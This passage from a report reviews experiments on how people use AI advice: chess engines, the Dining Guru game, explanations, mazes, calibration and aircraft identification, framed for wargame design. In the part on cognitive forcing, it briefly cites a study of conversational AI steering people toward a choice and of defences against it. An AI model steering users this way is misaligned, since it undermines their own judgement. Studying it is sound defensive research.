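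In simulations with a single piece of advice per game, Valuemax's advice outperformed Stockfish's at every level tested, by over 2% for players rated 800 but only about 0.3% for those rated 2400. Stockfish did better when advice was frequent enough, because the program then supplied many of the difficult follow-up moves. This required the program to choose more than half of the moves for the weakest players, but only 5% for the strongest.

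Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 people from chess clubs, who played 600 games. Below a rating of 2000, players did significantly better after a Valuemax move than after Stockfish's move or a typical human one, and for the weakest group the gap was more than 35%. Above 2000, Valuemax and Stockfish did equally well. The researchers had picked positions where they expected a difference of at least 20%, so the experiment shows that such positions exist but not how common they are.

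In this study the researchers made the engine's recommended move themselves and gave the players the resulting position. The players did worse because that position was too hard for them. The engine's move cannot have hurt them by making them lazy, since they had no advice to read or refuse.

The same fault could easily arise in a wargame. A program that looks several moves ahead may rate an ambitious encirclement highly because it simulates its own side completing every later step on time. If the adviser stops giving advice, or the staff stop following it halfway through, they are left with a plan that only the program could have carried out.

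### Why chess may not predict a wargame

A strong chess engine is nearly always right, so a player who accepts its move without thinking is almost always following good advice. The experiment by Poulidis and colleagues therefore provides little evidence about the most obvious danger of naming a single action, which is that it may be wrong.

Whether the adviser should name a move depends heavily on its accuracy. Suppose a player finds the right move 65% of the time after a warning, and always plays a move that the adviser names. Naming the move then gives the better immediate result if the adviser is right more than 65% of the time. A chess engine easily exceeds that threshold. An adviser that is right 70% of the time is only five points ahead, and extra mistakes on later moves could cancel the difference. A stronger player who finds the right move 80% of the time after a warning would do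 worse from the start if this adviser named the move. Naming the move would compare better if players caught some of the adviser's errors.

Flagging that a decision matters also depends on accurate scoring. A chess engine can identify a critical moment because it can score every legal move and detect when one is far better than the others. If a wargame program's scores depend on guesses about the enemy, it will flag some trivial decisions and miss some important ones. The chess result for attention signals comes from a program that rarely makes either mistake.

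A chess engine also has the same information about the position as the player, so a chess experiment cannot show whether advice leads players to neglect information the program lacks. A wargame player may have such information, such as a private assurance from an ally that nobody entered into the program. *Does AI Crowd Out Context* examines this problem with radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the algorithm did not have. Without the prediction, the history improved their assessments most in the cases where it was most valuable. When they saw both, that relationship reversed. If wargame players react in the same way, naming a move could lead them to neglect the information that justifies having a human decide.

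### Advice before or after the player's own choice

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's final judgement to stay close to the first answer they see or think of. A player who sees the recommendation first tends to ask whether that plan is good enough, instead of what the best plan would be. Designers who worry about this can make the player choose before seeing the recommendation, as researchers often do to measure how much advice influences people. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for instance, uses this procedure with personal finance decisions.

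Choosing before seeing the advice reduces its influence but doesn't remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had made their own estimate moved about halfway towards the AI's on average (a weight of advice of 0.51). In a statistical model of their final answers, their own estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41. Under time pressure the two were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, but not if it is much worse. The shift under time pressure is a concern for wargames because players who are short of time are also less able to check the advice.

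The player's own first answer can also become an anchor. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul asked players at chess tournaments to evaluate positions from past games, then let them revise their evaluations after advice from a stronger or weaker source. The advice did not narrow the gap between weaker and stronger players, even though weaker players had more to correct and so should have gained most from good advice. This was partly because weaker players lost more by sticking to their first evaluation when the advice was good.

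A softer approach is to delay the advice and let players decide whether to wait for it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested this with short, time-critical medical cases, in which participants judged whether a patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Of 132 correct answers in one count, participants gave 88 before the recommendation appeared, 29 as a first answer after seeing it, and only 15 as corrections of an earlier mistake. One participant said the advice was mostly "confirming what I planned already."

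The delay also limited the damage from bad advice. The program was due to show a wrong recommendation in 102 decisions, but in 31 of them the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. Participants switched to a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation in only two cases, and gave a wrong first answer after seeing it in six more. In 26 cases the participant had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared, so the adviser cannot have caused those errors. Because the delay also made correct advice less useful, a designer would want to know how often the adviser is right before choosing the length of the wait.

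Making people stop and think, which researchers call cognitive forcing, does not reliably help either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested it as a defence against conversational AI that steers people towards a particular choice. People with no protection followed the steered recommendation 71.7% of the time. A plain warning during the conversation cut this to 53.7%. Adding cognitive forcing to the warning gave 63.0%, which was not statistically distinguishable from either of the other two results. The experiment cannot rule out a modest effect in either direction, but it does not support the idea that an extra thinking step must improve on a simple warning. It measured only how often people followed advice meant to manipulate them, not whether they still accepted good advice.

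### Advice on request

A 12-week field experiment with chess-club members suggests that players are poor at judging when they need help, although letting them ask for advice seems to respect their judgement. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the 216 participants had at least a year of training, and about half were 18 or younger.

*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes an experiment in which all players practised against an engine set to their own level. In certain positions, an alert signalled that there was an optimal move to find. After the player moved, the program either confirmed that the move was right or revealed and explained the one they had missed. Only one group also had a button they could press to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. Players with the button improved by 30% over the training period, compared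 with 64% for players without it.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that players with the button used it sparingly at first, but by the end were asking for the answer every three or four moves. Strong players overused it too. Players knew the drawback, and one said in an interview that the button "won't win me games against humans later on." The difference between the groups remained when the researchers retested them weeks after the training. Some of it may reflect less practice, because the group with the button also completed fewer training games.

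These figures measure what players learned, not whether the button helped them in the games where they pressed it. Learning is the right measure for a wargame meant to train officers. It matters less if the adviser will always be available, although a commander who has practised only with an adviser will struggle if the connection fails. The researchers suggest making players wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of requests, but they did not test either remedy in the experiment.

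Players also ask for advice at the wrong moments. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 users of an online chess platform who could request AI feedback on their play. The users were far more likely to request it after a success than after a failure, but feedback on failures improved their later performance, while feedback on successes made it worse. An adviser that waits for a request may therefore give no feedback on the mistakes a player could learn most from. In the 12-week experiment, the group that improved most received a warning before the move and a correction after it, without having to ask. That sequence suits training, but the correction comes too late to save the move. To improve the decision, the adviser would have to show its answer after the player has chosen and before the choice takes effect.

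## Do explanations lead players to accept the right advice?

A program can explain why it made a recommendation by showing the player expected scores, source data or a written argument. In experiments, explanations have often increased acceptance of bad advice as well as good, though designers hope they will help players accept only the good. Explanations have worked best when people could easily use them to check the advice.

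### The restaurant game

A US Army Research Laboratory experiment tested explanations in the restaurant game with the "Dining Guru". Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, report the results for 529 people who played it online. Three diners eat out together again and again and split each bill equally. Each orders either a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. A player who orders lobster gets the better dish, while the other two pay two-thirds of its price. The player's "dining points" for a meal depend on what everyone orders:

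| | Player orders hotdog | Player orders lobster |
|---|---|---|
| Both co-diners order hotdog | 20.00 | 24.00 |
| One co-diner orders hotdog | 12.00 | 17.14 |
| Neither orders hotdog | 8.57 | 13.33 |

These figures fit a rule in which a diner's points equal the quality of the dish divided by the diner's share of the bill. Suppose a hotdog costs 10 and has a quality of 200, and a lobster costs 30 and has a quality of 400. If only the player orders lobster, the bill is 50, each diner pays 16.67, and the player gets 400 / 16.67 = 24 points. The same values produce the other five figures.

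In every row, a diner earns more by ordering lobster, so lobster is the better order for a single meal. But three diners get 20 points each if they all order hotdogs and only 13.33 if they all order lobster. When the meals repeat, a diner's order also affects what the others order next. The game is a three-player version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which researchers have used to study arms races.

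The two co-diners were simple programs that usually copied the player's previous order. Sometimes they "betrayed" the player by ordering lobster after the player ordered hotdog, or "forgave" the player by ordering hotdog after the player ordered lobster. Each person played three games of 55 to 60 rounds, without knowing how long a game would last. In the first game, the co-diners betrayed so often that lobster was the better order. In the second, hotdog was better. In the third, the co-diners forgave so often that lobster was better. Players had to work out how the co-diners behaved in each game and adjust their orders.

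### How the Dining Guru reached its advice

The Guru estimated from the rounds played so far how often the co-diners ordered a hotdog in response to a hotdog and in response to a lobster. It then used the payoff table to calculate the expected points for each order.

Suppose that the player keeps repeating the same order, that the co-diners act independently, and that each answers a hotdog with a hotdog 80% of the time. After a hotdog, both will order hotdogs in 64% of rounds (0.8 × 0.8), exactly one will in 32%, and neither will in 4%. The expected value of ordering hotdog is

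(0.64 × 20) + (0.32 × 12) + (0.04 × 8.57) ≈ 17.0 points.

If each co-diner answers a lobster with a hotdog 10% of the time, the expected value of ordering lobster is

(0.01 × 24) + (0.18 × 17.14) + (0.81 × 13.33) ≈ 14.1 points.

The Guru should therefore recommend hotdog. If it misjudges the 80% rate as 55%, its calculated value for hotdog falls to 13.7 and it recommends lobster instead. The two orders are worth the same when the estimate is about 58%, so a moderate error in one input can reverse the advice.

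Schaffer and colleagues built 12 versions of the Guru and gave each player one of them. Half included an explanation, a bar chart above the recommendation showing the expected points per round for each order. Half were automated, while the others required the player to enter the co-diners' rates with two sliders before getting any advice. The versions also had three levels of error, in which the Guru used its estimates unchanged or randomly shifted them by up to 25 or 50 percentage points. At the highest level, its recommendation changed almost every round.

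Players saw the recommendation only if they moved the mouse over the Guru. The researchers told them that the Guru's advice might not be the best and that they could ignore it.

### What the players did with the advice

Players chose the better order in 59% of rounds, compared with 78% for the error-free Guru. Even that version made mistakes, mostly in early rounds when it had little information about the co-diners. The word "flawless" in the title of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) is therefore misleading.

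The Guru with moderate errors scored 68% and the one with large errors 60%. Schaffer and colleagues conclude that players were better off on average following the advice at any error level. But the version with large errors had an advantage of only one percentage point, and players outscored it in two of the three games (70% against 63%, and 62% against 60%), so ignoring it wasn't unreasonable. Every group had a Guru, so the experiment did not measure how people would have played without one.

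The researchers counted an order as acceptance if it matched the Guru's last recommendation. The average acceptance rate was 33%, which the Army Research Laboratory described as two-thirds of decisions disagreeing with the AI. That description is doubtful because, with only two possible orders, a player who is right 59% of the time and an adviser who is right 78% of the time will agree by chance in about 55% of rounds if their errors are unrelated. The rate was probably lower because rounds in which the player never consulted the Guru counted as non-acceptance. If so, much of the apparent disagreement came from players who had not looked at the advice.

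Explanations had no overall effect on acceptance. The researchers then divided the players into four groups by how familiar they said they were with this kind of game. In the least familiar group, acceptance was about 30% without an explanation and 40% with one. Explanations had no significant effect in the other three groups.

Players who claimed greater familiarity accepted less advice but later reported more trust in the Guru. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these players may have been polite to the experimenters, or may have thought the advice was good but their own judgement better. Relying on the questionnaire alone would have misled researchers about which players used the Guru most.

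We do not know whether the extra acceptance among the least familiar players was appropriate, because the researchers did not report it separately for right and wrong advice. It probably helped on average, since the AI's advice averaged about 69% across the three error levels and players averaged only 59%. But people who accept more advice at random from a better player will also improve, even if they do not understand the bar chart.

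### Lower awareness is not the same as following bad advice

Schaffer and colleagues also measured situation awareness, or how well players knew the current state of the game. During the second game, they hid the screen and asked players to estimate how often they had ordered hotdogs and how each co-diner responded to each order. Among the players who claimed the most familiarity, those with explanations scored lower than those without.

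The researchers describe this result as automation bias, but the experiment does not show that these players followed more wrong advice. According to the Army Research Laboratory, lower awareness was not associated with more agreement with the AI's suggestions.

Schaffer and colleagues think the most likely cause was information overload, because the bar chart gave players one more thing to read. Another possibility is that players who could see the expected points had less reason to remember the co-diners' rates. Forgetting the rates would do harm only when the advice was wrong, because a player who doesn't remember that the co-diners usually return a hotdog is unlikely to notice when the Guru assumes the opposite. The lower score is a reason to worry about later mistakes, but it doesn't show that players made them.

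Another result from the same experiment is closer to automation bias. Players who had to enter the rates themselves accepted less advice when the Guru made more errors, but players with the automated Guru did not. Someone who had just entered the co-diners' rates was well placed to notice that the advice kept changing for no reason. The automated version was also easier to consult, and people consulted it more often, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noticing errors.

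### When explanations make all advice more convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, examined right and wrong advice separately. They asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose reviews and questions on which the AI was roughly as accurate as people, scoring 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. About 100 people took part in each condition.

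This choice corrected a problem with earlier studies, in which the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues on detecting fake hotel reviews, for example, people scored 51% alone, the AI scored 87% alone, and people who saw the AI's advice with explanations scored about 75%. With a gap that large, anything that makes people accept more advice will raise their score, and accepting all of it would have raised their score to 87%.

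People judging beer reviews scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, better than either people or the AI scored alone. When an explanation highlighting the most influential words was added, the score was 88%, which was not a significant difference. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes easily and learned to rely on the AI less.

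The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with its doubtful recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Even if an explanation makes a player doubt a recommendation, the player still has to find a better option.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined two assessments, one of photographs and one of technical specifications. They arranged the cases so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Showing people that the assessments agreed still made them accept more of the advice, but showing them a disagreement did not change their decisions.

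Some participants also saw written explanations, which likewise made them accept more advice, whether or not it was right. Their decisions became more accurate overall, as one would expect when the adviser is right three times in four.

The finding about agreement matters for wargames because an adviser may combine several programs. A display could show that a simulation and a language model both recommend the same strike on a radar. That should reassure a player only if the two programs tend to make different mistakes. If both use the same out-of-date weather report, they may well recommend the same weapon even though its sensor does not work through cloud.

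### When checking is cheap

Explanations did reduce over-reliance in a maze task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people. Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI recommended the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted, and this path went through a wall whenever the recommendation was wrong.

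The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. In the small mazes, people accepted wrong advice about as often with the highlighted path as without it. The path had no clear effect in the medium mazes either, although the researchers had expected it to help there. In the large mazes, people with the path accepted less wrong advice and chose the correct exit more often.

Solving a small maze is about as easy as checking a path through it. Solving a large one is slow, but following a highlighted line to see whether it hits a wall is still fairly quick. The explanation therefore saves the most effort when the problem is hard to solve and the answer is easy to check.

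The format of the explanation mattered even when the information was the same. In a second study, people saw the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", and had to match each word to a step in the maze to check it. The written directions did no better than the recommendation alone, and people accepted more wrong advice with them than with the highlighted path.

In a third, smaller study, the researchers made the AI's mistakes as obvious as they could by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong recommendation. People evidently reject bad advice when they can see that it is bad. Designers cannot simply copy this display, because an AI that could detect its own mistakes this reliably would not make the wrong recommendation.

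### Why people check some advice and not other advice

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by proposing that people weigh the effort of each option against its benefit. A person can accept the advice unchecked, solve the problem alone, or check the advice. Checking takes time and mental effort, and it helps only when it prevents an error. People therefore accept advice unchecked more often when an explanation is long or difficult, even if it contains everything they need to find a mistake in the advice.

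They varied the benefit of checking advice by changing the payment for each correct answer. People accepted wrong advice less often when a correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If an adviser is wrong one time in five, a person who catches every error gains an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate but only 0.2 cents at the lower one, which is little reason to spend a minute checking.

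In the last study, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. On a scale where an unexplained recommendation came with 100 credits, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one. These differences were worth at most about two cents, but they support the idea that people value explanations because explanations save effort.

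Fok and Weld (2023) apply a similar idea to the wider research in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. For example, a person can verify an AI's answer about where Einstein was born if the explanation highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that names the town. But highlighting the words that most influenced an AI's judgement of a film review does not show whether the judgement is right.

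Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's recommendation and stated confidence were enough without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers varied how much effort checking took and measured the effect.

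The Dining Guru's bar chart made its advice hard to check. It showed players the totals, for example 13.7 points for hotdog and 14.1 for lobster, but not the estimated rates behind them. Players could find the co-diners' actual rates in another panel, but would then have had to repeat the calculation themselves. If the Guru had displayed its 55% estimate next to an observed rate of 80%, players could have spotted the error without any arithmetic. If explanations help by making advice easier to check, this display should have helped, but Schaffer and colleagues did not test it.

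### Written arguments from language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any recommendation, right or wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the Army Research Laboratory, tested such arguments on 320 people. Participants predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They saw a short description and a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt. Some participants also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot, while the rest saw no explanation.

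None of the explanations significantly changed the accuracy of people's decisions. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanation did not increase acceptance further, and people took much longer to decide after reading it. Acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and sometimes more.

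People could verify almost nothing in these tasks. A student who studies for five to ten hours a week and has never failed a class may still have failed this one, and people can't discover that by carefully reading an argument based on those facts, even when the facts are correct. A wargame player has the same difficulty with an argument that an enemy commander will probably retreat.

Written explanations worked much better in one of the three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, 27 people tried to find the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either written or a heat map of the image. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but the explanation did not raise it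 further (48.8%). Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

A second experiment used similar puzzles with separate groups of 20 people. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. People who saw a language model's explanation chose the AI's answer 84.2% of the time when it was right, but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers. No form of explanation made people significantly more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone.

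The third experiment used LSAT logic questions, again with groups of 20 and an AI that was right 60% of the time. One group saw probabilities for the possible answers. The results for the other three were:

| What people saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
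| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People given the language model's explanation accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Designers want explanations to have this effect, but Marusich and colleagues found the opposite. People given the explanation also did better than the AI would have done alone, although they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

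The difference fits the idea that explanations help more when they are easier to check. A reader can compare each step of a logical argument with the text of the question and may find one that does not follow. A written description of a visual pattern is harder to check because the reader has to match the words to shapes, much like the written directions in the maze. But Cohen and colleagues did not isolate this cause. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write explanations for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions, so the explanations may also have differed in quality. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, with only 20 people in a group.

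The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had found no benefit from them on logic questions. Each was at most two sentences long. For wrong answers, the researchers had written a supporting argument in the same style as the genuine explanations. An argument that short can hide the flaw a reader needs to find. A longer one gives the reader more steps to check but takes longer to read.

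### Sources, reasons and the adviser's real calculation

Sources can be easier to check than an AI's explanations. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on language models, while links to sources helped them reject more wrong answers.

In a wargame, the equivalent of a source might be the reconnaissance report behind a claim that a bridge is undefended. A player who sees that the report is two days old has good reason to doubt a plan that relies on it, but a fluent written explanation could leave out the date.

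Researchers disagree about whether an explanation also has to describe how the program actually reached its answer, a property they call faithfulness. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than being able to check the answer. If a language model's explanation is that a ship has enough fuel to reach a port, the player can compare the fuel with the distance whether or not the model used either figure to choose the port.

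Both positions can be right because they concern different uses. A player deciding on one move mainly needs to know whether that move is sound. Someone who will use the adviser for months also needs to learn when it tends to fail, and will learn this wrongly if the reasons it gives are invented.

### What a wargame player can check

Even a good explanation may let a player check only part of a recommendation. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route. If the AI draws a path to one exit, a person can see that the path works but cannot tell whether another is shorter. They predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each of the three exits. They did not run the experiment, but the logic applies to military plans. A map of one strike route can show a player that an aircraft will reach the radar and return,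 but not whether the strike is better than a long-range shot.

A recommendation can be right even when its explanation is faulty. The adviser may recommend the right bridge for a bad reason, and a player who rejects the plan because of that reason will lose a good option. This could not happen in the maze experiments, because the researchers gave every right recommendation a valid path and every wrong one a path through a wall. Real explanations are a less reliable sign of whether the advice is right, so the maze results probably show what explanations can do at their best.

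Some parts of a plan are still easy to check. In the Air Force's DASH-2 wargame, one faulty plan paired an infrared sensor with a target under cloud. A display that showed the sensor type next to the cloud cover would let an operator find that fault in seconds, while a paragraph about the weapon's long range and high accuracy would probably make it harder to notice. Similar displays could help operators check fuel, timing and rules of engagement, but they couldn't confirm a guess about what the enemy will do.

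Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of appropriate reliance where the outcome depends on such guesses. If two loan applicants look identical and the AI recommends lending to both, one may repay and the other default. It makes little sense to call accepting the advice appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld propose judging whether the person followed whichever judgment, their own or the AI's, was more likely to be right given what was known at the time. By that standard, a commander can be right to accept a sound plan that fails through bad luck. To apply the standard, a researcher needs a good estimate of how often the commander and the adviser would each be right, which a few plays of a wargame cannot provide.

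Explanations can also show which of the adviser's assumptions a player is well placed to correct. In the earlier radar example, the player cannot easily check the program's estimate of the chance of success, but knows how much losing an aircraft would matter.

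## Do players make use of what the adviser says about its own uncertainty?

Players respond to uncertainty displays (any signs that advice may be wrong), but often only slightly, and in several experiments their response did not help them reject bad advice. A display can improve a decision only if it is accurate, the player acts on it, and the player has a better option than following the advice.

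### What the uncertainty is about

Suppose an adviser recommends a long-range shot at an enemy radar. It may be uncertain about the facts, such as whether the radar is still where a two-day-old photograph showed it. It may also be uncertain about the outcome, because the missile can miss even if the radar is there. There is also the adviser's reliability, meaning how often the option it recommends is the best one.

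Uncertainty about the situation, about chance outcomes and about the adviser's own judgment each call for a different response. Players could send a reconnaissance flight to find a radar, but they can't know beforehand whether a missile will hit. If they doubt the adviser, they have reason to compare its choice with their own. A display that shows only "60%" may leave players unsure which kind of uncertainty it describes. A shot with a 60% chance of success may still clearly be the best option available, so a player who reads the figure as the adviser's reliability could reject good advice.

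Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) use a similar distinction in *Missing Pieces*, a study of software that recommends working hours to drivers for companies such as Uber. Demand for rides varies whatever the software does. The software adds uncertainty of its own because it must estimate earnings from past data.

Designers can display uncertainty in several forms. A verbal label such as "low confidence" is quick to read, but two players may understand it differently. A percentage is easier to compare with one's own judgement, though it can look more exact than the evidence justifies. A range suits quantities, so a player who sees "20 to 30 hours" can tell that a convoy may be late, provided the display also shows how often the true figure falls inside the range. A graded symbol, such as an aircraft icon that fades as its identity becomes less certain, keeps the information where the player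 is already looking, on the map, but few people could tell a 60% fade from a 70% one.

### Calibration

A stated probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. When a calibrated adviser gives 100 recommendations with 90% confidence, about 90 of them are right.

Programs are often overconfident. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) trained an image-recognition program to tell skin cancers from harmless moles. On the 15 images in their experiment, its average confidence was 88%, but it was right on only 12, or 80%. They then applied a standard correction, which adjusts a program's confidence to match its record on other images, and its average confidence fell to 80%.

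A language model's confidence can be much further from its actual accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a puzzle game where it had to pick the piece that a human partner described. The probabilities the model computed while producing its answers implied an average confidence of 97%, but it picked the right piece 53% of the time. When the researchers separately asked it to divide its belief among all the available pieces, it gave the one it had picked an average of 55%. A displayed percentage can therefore differ greatly depending on how it was obtained, which the player usually can't see.

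To be useful, a confidence figure has to be higher for right advice than for wrong advice, as well as calibrated. An adviser that is right 80% of the time could show "80%" beside every recommendation and be perfectly calibrated, but players couldn't tell which fifth of its advice to reject. One measure of this is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless figure scores 50% and a perfect one 100%. The belief that GPT-4.1 reported scored 65%.

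Designers of wargame advisers, unlike designers of image-recognition programs, usually lack the many comparable decisions with known answers needed to check calibration. A few plays of a crisis game cannot show whether plans given a 70% chance of success work about 70% of the time. If the percentage comes from thousands of simulated battles, it is how often the plan worked in the simulation, and it will be wrong if the simulated enemy behaves unlike the real opponent.

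### When should a player switch?

Suppose a player has to choose between two options, one of them correct, and is 60% sure of the first. The adviser recommends the second. If the player's 60% is well calibrated and the two judgements are independent, 100 such decisions would on average turn out like this:

| | Adviser right 80% of the time | Adviser right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 33 |
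| Only the adviser right | 32 | 22 |
| Only the player right | 12 | 27 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 18 |

With two options, the player and the adviser disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The better adviser disagrees with the player in 44 cases and is right in 32 of them, or 73%, so the player should switch. The weaker one disagrees in 49 cases and is right in 22, or 45%, so the player should not. In general, if the player is right with probability p and the adviser with probability a, the chance that the adviser is right when they disagree is

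a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)].

This is above one half exactly when a is greater than p. The player should follow whichever of the two is more likely to be right, and so needs to estimate how likely each is to be right.

In practice the two judgements are rarely independent, because the player and the adviser often look at the same poor photograph. If both were right in 55 cases instead of 48, the better adviser alone would be right in 25 and the player alone in five. Switching would then be correct in 83% of disagreements instead of 73%, so it would still be the better choice. Having more than two options complicates the calculation, because the player and adviser can then disagree and both be wrong.

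One of the two possible mistakes may also be worse than the other. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is four times as bad as letting an enemy one through, a player should fire only when at least 80% sure that the aircraft is hostile. If the adviser calls it hostile and has a 73% chance of being right, that is not enough to justify firing. A player who rejects the advice may be sensibly avoiding the worse mistake, even if the refusal looks like algorithm aversion in the data.

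### An adviser described as tested or still in testing

The largest experiment on statements about an adviser's reliability used a simulated military task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail.

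Participants began with five untimed practice rounds, in which they were told whether each answer was right. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder. Participants had ten or seven seconds to look at the aircraft, and some of its features were partly or completely hidden. After giving a first answer, they usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

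The recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained. Horowitz and Kahn call these the high-confidence and low-confidence versions, although participants saw no probability in either. They also randomised whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This understates the advice's influence, because in many rounds it agreed with their first answer. The advice was right at random about half the time, so it would have contradicted about half of all first answers, however good the participant was. If nearly all the changes came in those rounds, participants changed their answer in about 46% of disagreements.

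The label made little difference. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical models, describing the adviser as fully tested raised the rate of switching by 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the human analyst. With thousands of participants, even effects this small were statistically significant. People switched most often for the fully tested human. When the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI than for the human, perhaps because they expected an unfinished algorithm to be better than a trainee.

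Participants who had done well in practice paid more attention to the label. Those with a perfect practice score switched in about 20% of rounds when the AI was fully tested and 16% when it was not. Those who got every practice round wrong switched in more than 25%, whichever label they saw. This pattern is reasonable under the switching rule. Even a half-trained algorithm may do better than a player who keeps getting the answer wrong, so only a capable player needs to know how good the adviser is.

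The experiment cannot show whether the label helped anyone, because the fully tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. People who gave it more weight, in line with its description, gained nothing.

### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

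The cadets switched answers less often than the matched public but responded far more to the label saying whether the adviser was fully tested. They switched in 8.5% of cases when it was fully tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the public. Both groups responded similarly to the AI and the human analyst. The cadets switched in 6.5% of cases for the AI and 6.1% for the analyst, and the public in 12.1% and 11.1%. With 702 people, the researchers could easily have missed a label effect as small as the one in the full survey, so the matched public may have responded slightly to the label.

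These rates conflict with the paper's summary statistics, which put switching at 14% of advised cases for the cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the overall rates of 6.5% and 11.6% given in the text. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. They most likely got the lower figures by dividing the switches in one condition by the advised cases in both. The public's rates for the two labels add up to 23.1%, and its rates for the AI and the human add up to 23.2%, which match the summary figure. The cadets' rates add up to 13.1% and 12.6%, slightly below 14%.

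If this explanation is right, the true switching rates within each condition are about double. Cadets would have switched in about 17% of cases when the adviser was labelled fully tested and 9% when it was labelled still in testing, and the public in about 23% of cases under either label. Cadets would still have switched nearly twice as often for the fully tested adviser, but the gap would grow from about four percentage points to about eight.

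### Did the cadets make better use of the advice?

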